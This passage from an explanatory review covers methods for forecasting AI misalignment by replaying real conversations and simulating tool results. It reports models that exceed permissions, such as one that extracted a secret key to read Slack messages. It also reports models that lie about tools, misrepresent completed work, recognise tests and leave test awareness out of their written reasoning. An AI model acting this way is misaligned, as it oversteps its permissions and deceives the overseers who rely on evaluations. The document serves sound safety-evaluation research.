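The first factor on the right is the effect of the changed conversations, since the model and the replay software stay the same. The second is the effect of the environment, since the model and its users' conversations stay the same. These effects can cancel out. If older conversations double the estimate and a poor environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

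The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must have distorted that rate at least eightfold (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools that depend on a changing outside world are a harder problem.

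This second factor is close to a direct measure of how rebuilding changes behaviour. It shows that a model can act very differently even when nearly all the words of a conversation are kept. The factor also includes any effect of removing personal details, because the replayed model reads the edited text, but the study does not measure that effect separately.

Changes in the conversations still affect the rate. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent traffic.

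### Whether a replay looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. The researchers therefore gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each record came from real use or an evaluation. They also used another monitor to look for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

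| Source of the context | Classed as a test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (software problems) | 100.00 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93 | 1.46 |

Across all the hand-built tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mainly involved schoolwork or people trying out the model's abilities.

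The similar rates for real and replayed conversations show that replaying adds no obvious sign of a test. But GPT-5.2 never had to choose between a real reply and a replayed one, so the two may still be distinguishable. The researchers ran that harder comparison for coding agents.

### Inventing a tool's results

An agent may call hundreds of tools in one session, and each result can depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could also delete data or leak secrets while being tested for such behaviour. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model write the result each tool would probably have returned.

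They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the start of each session with the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would fool it half the time. The basic simulator fooled it in 11.6% of cases, and a simulator with four kinds of added evidence did so in 49.5%:

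- The original session lets the simulator repeat a result when the new agent makes the same call, including temporary failures.
- A copy of the code from the time of the session lets it run many commands and report what actually happens.
- A database of past tool calls shows what each tool's results usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services lets it look up information without changing anything.

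Each kind of evidence helped by itself, and combining them helped more. Reproducing failures is especially important for safety because, as the researchers note, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulator in which every command worked would leave out many of the situations where that behaviour occurs.

The 49.5% figure comes from one judge and applies to sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. The original session also helps less when the new agent takes a very different path. However, a separate check supports the method. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its misalignment rates were close to those in the real sessions.

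OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

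These replays were less convincing. Astra's simulated endings passed as real 42.6% of the time. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so their rate is not an exact baseline, but Astra and Sol worked on the same tasks. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model expressed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks doesn't remove cases where a model was aware but left it out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does.

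### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot access ChatGPT's private traffic, and some developers have no usable conversations of their own. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. So old conversations with other models still provided some useful information about how the new ones would behave.

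Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where this substitute fails. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use. But for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the errors in the predicted rates were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they offer few chances for the failures that arise in long tasks.

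Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned replies. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that both scores mostly reflect common faults such as poor instruction-following. As with the voice assistants, agreement on ranking is little help in estimating how often a model will fail.

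### Training agents on invented results

Simulated tools can also be used for training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained agents in DreamGym, where a language model generates the result of every action. They then tested these agents in the environments that DreamGym imitates and compared them with agents trained in those environments, a control that OpenAI's work lacks.

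The simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on recorded sessions. For each recorded step, another model explained why the action led to its result, and the simulator learnt to produce the explanation and then the result. During the agent's training, the simulator receives the task, the session so far, the agent's latest action and some similar past steps. It writes what the agent will read next and awards one point if the agent completes the task.

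DreamGym also invents new tasks by varying those that the agent sometimes completes. It scores each task by the variance of the rewards from n attempts:

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average. If four of eight attempts succeed, V is 0.25, the highest possible value. If all succeed or all fail, V is 0, and the agent can learn little from the task at that stage.

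The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three models and two reinforcement learning methods. A step is one action and its result.

| Test environment | Trained on 80,000 real steps | Trained on invented results | Invented results, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (finding products) | 64.2 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 69.5 | 63.9 | 70.9 |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 6.4 | 11.8 | 12.2 |

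Agents trained on invented results did almost as well on WebShop as those trained on real ones. On ALFWorld they did worse with every model and method. A small amount of further training on real steps closed the gap on ALFWorld and put the WebShop agents well ahead of those trained only on real steps. Adding a few hours of human recordings to synthetic speech has a similar benefit.

The WebArena result is weaker evidence for invented results than it appears. WebArena is slow and hard to reset, so training directly in it barely worked, and the simulator was therefore compared with a weak control. Chen and colleagues write that their agents succeed on WebArena more than 30% of the time, but their detailed results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

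Three features of the design also helped the agents transfer. The simulator had learnt from real recordings, so the method still needs some real data, though the agents used none. The agents practised on extra tasks, and without these the success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. The researchers also converted real web pages into the same simple lists of page elements that the simulator produces, so the real inputs resembled the training inputs. A developer could not do this with a caller's voice without discarding the tone.

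The scores measure completed tasks, and nobody checked whether the agents respected users' restrictions. An agent could learn bad habits in an invented environment that wouldn't show up in its task scores. For example, if deleting a file in the simulator never destroys anything somebody needed, the agent has no reason to learn to ask first.

### What new traffic can still show

If the support line has deleted its old recordings, it can no longer find out whether an old approved reply suited the caller's voice. But if it can observe new calls, it can adapt OpenAI's same-model replay to measure how its rebuilding method affects a model. With callers' permission, it would briefly keep some new recordings, transcribe and re-synthesise them as it did the old calls, and have the current model answer both versions. It should also have the model answer each original recording twice, to show how much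 its replies vary by chance. A model that ignores distress will answer both versions the same way, so the company needs to repeat the comparison after training on the old rebuilt calls.

A company that is not allowed to keep even new recordings can grade calls as they happen and store only the counts. It could give the trained model to a random share of callers and the old model to the rest during the same weeks, so that changes in what people call about affect both groups equally. Before the trial starts, it should finalise the grader's instructions and write down its forecast. The grader must listen to the audio, not just read a transcript.

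The number of calls limits what such a check can detect. If a failure occurs in a proportion p of calls, the chance of finding at least one in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one caller in 500 is distressed and the model fails 1% of them. The failure occurs once in 50,000 calls, so the company would need about 150,000 calls for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If it can identify distressed callers, about 300 of their calls would give the same chance.

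These checks show whether the trained model behaves well with real callers, but not how much better it would have behaved if trained on the original recordings. Estimating that would require training a control model on the real contexts from new calls. The result would apply to the deleted calls only if the callers, their problems and the reasons for their feedback were similar.
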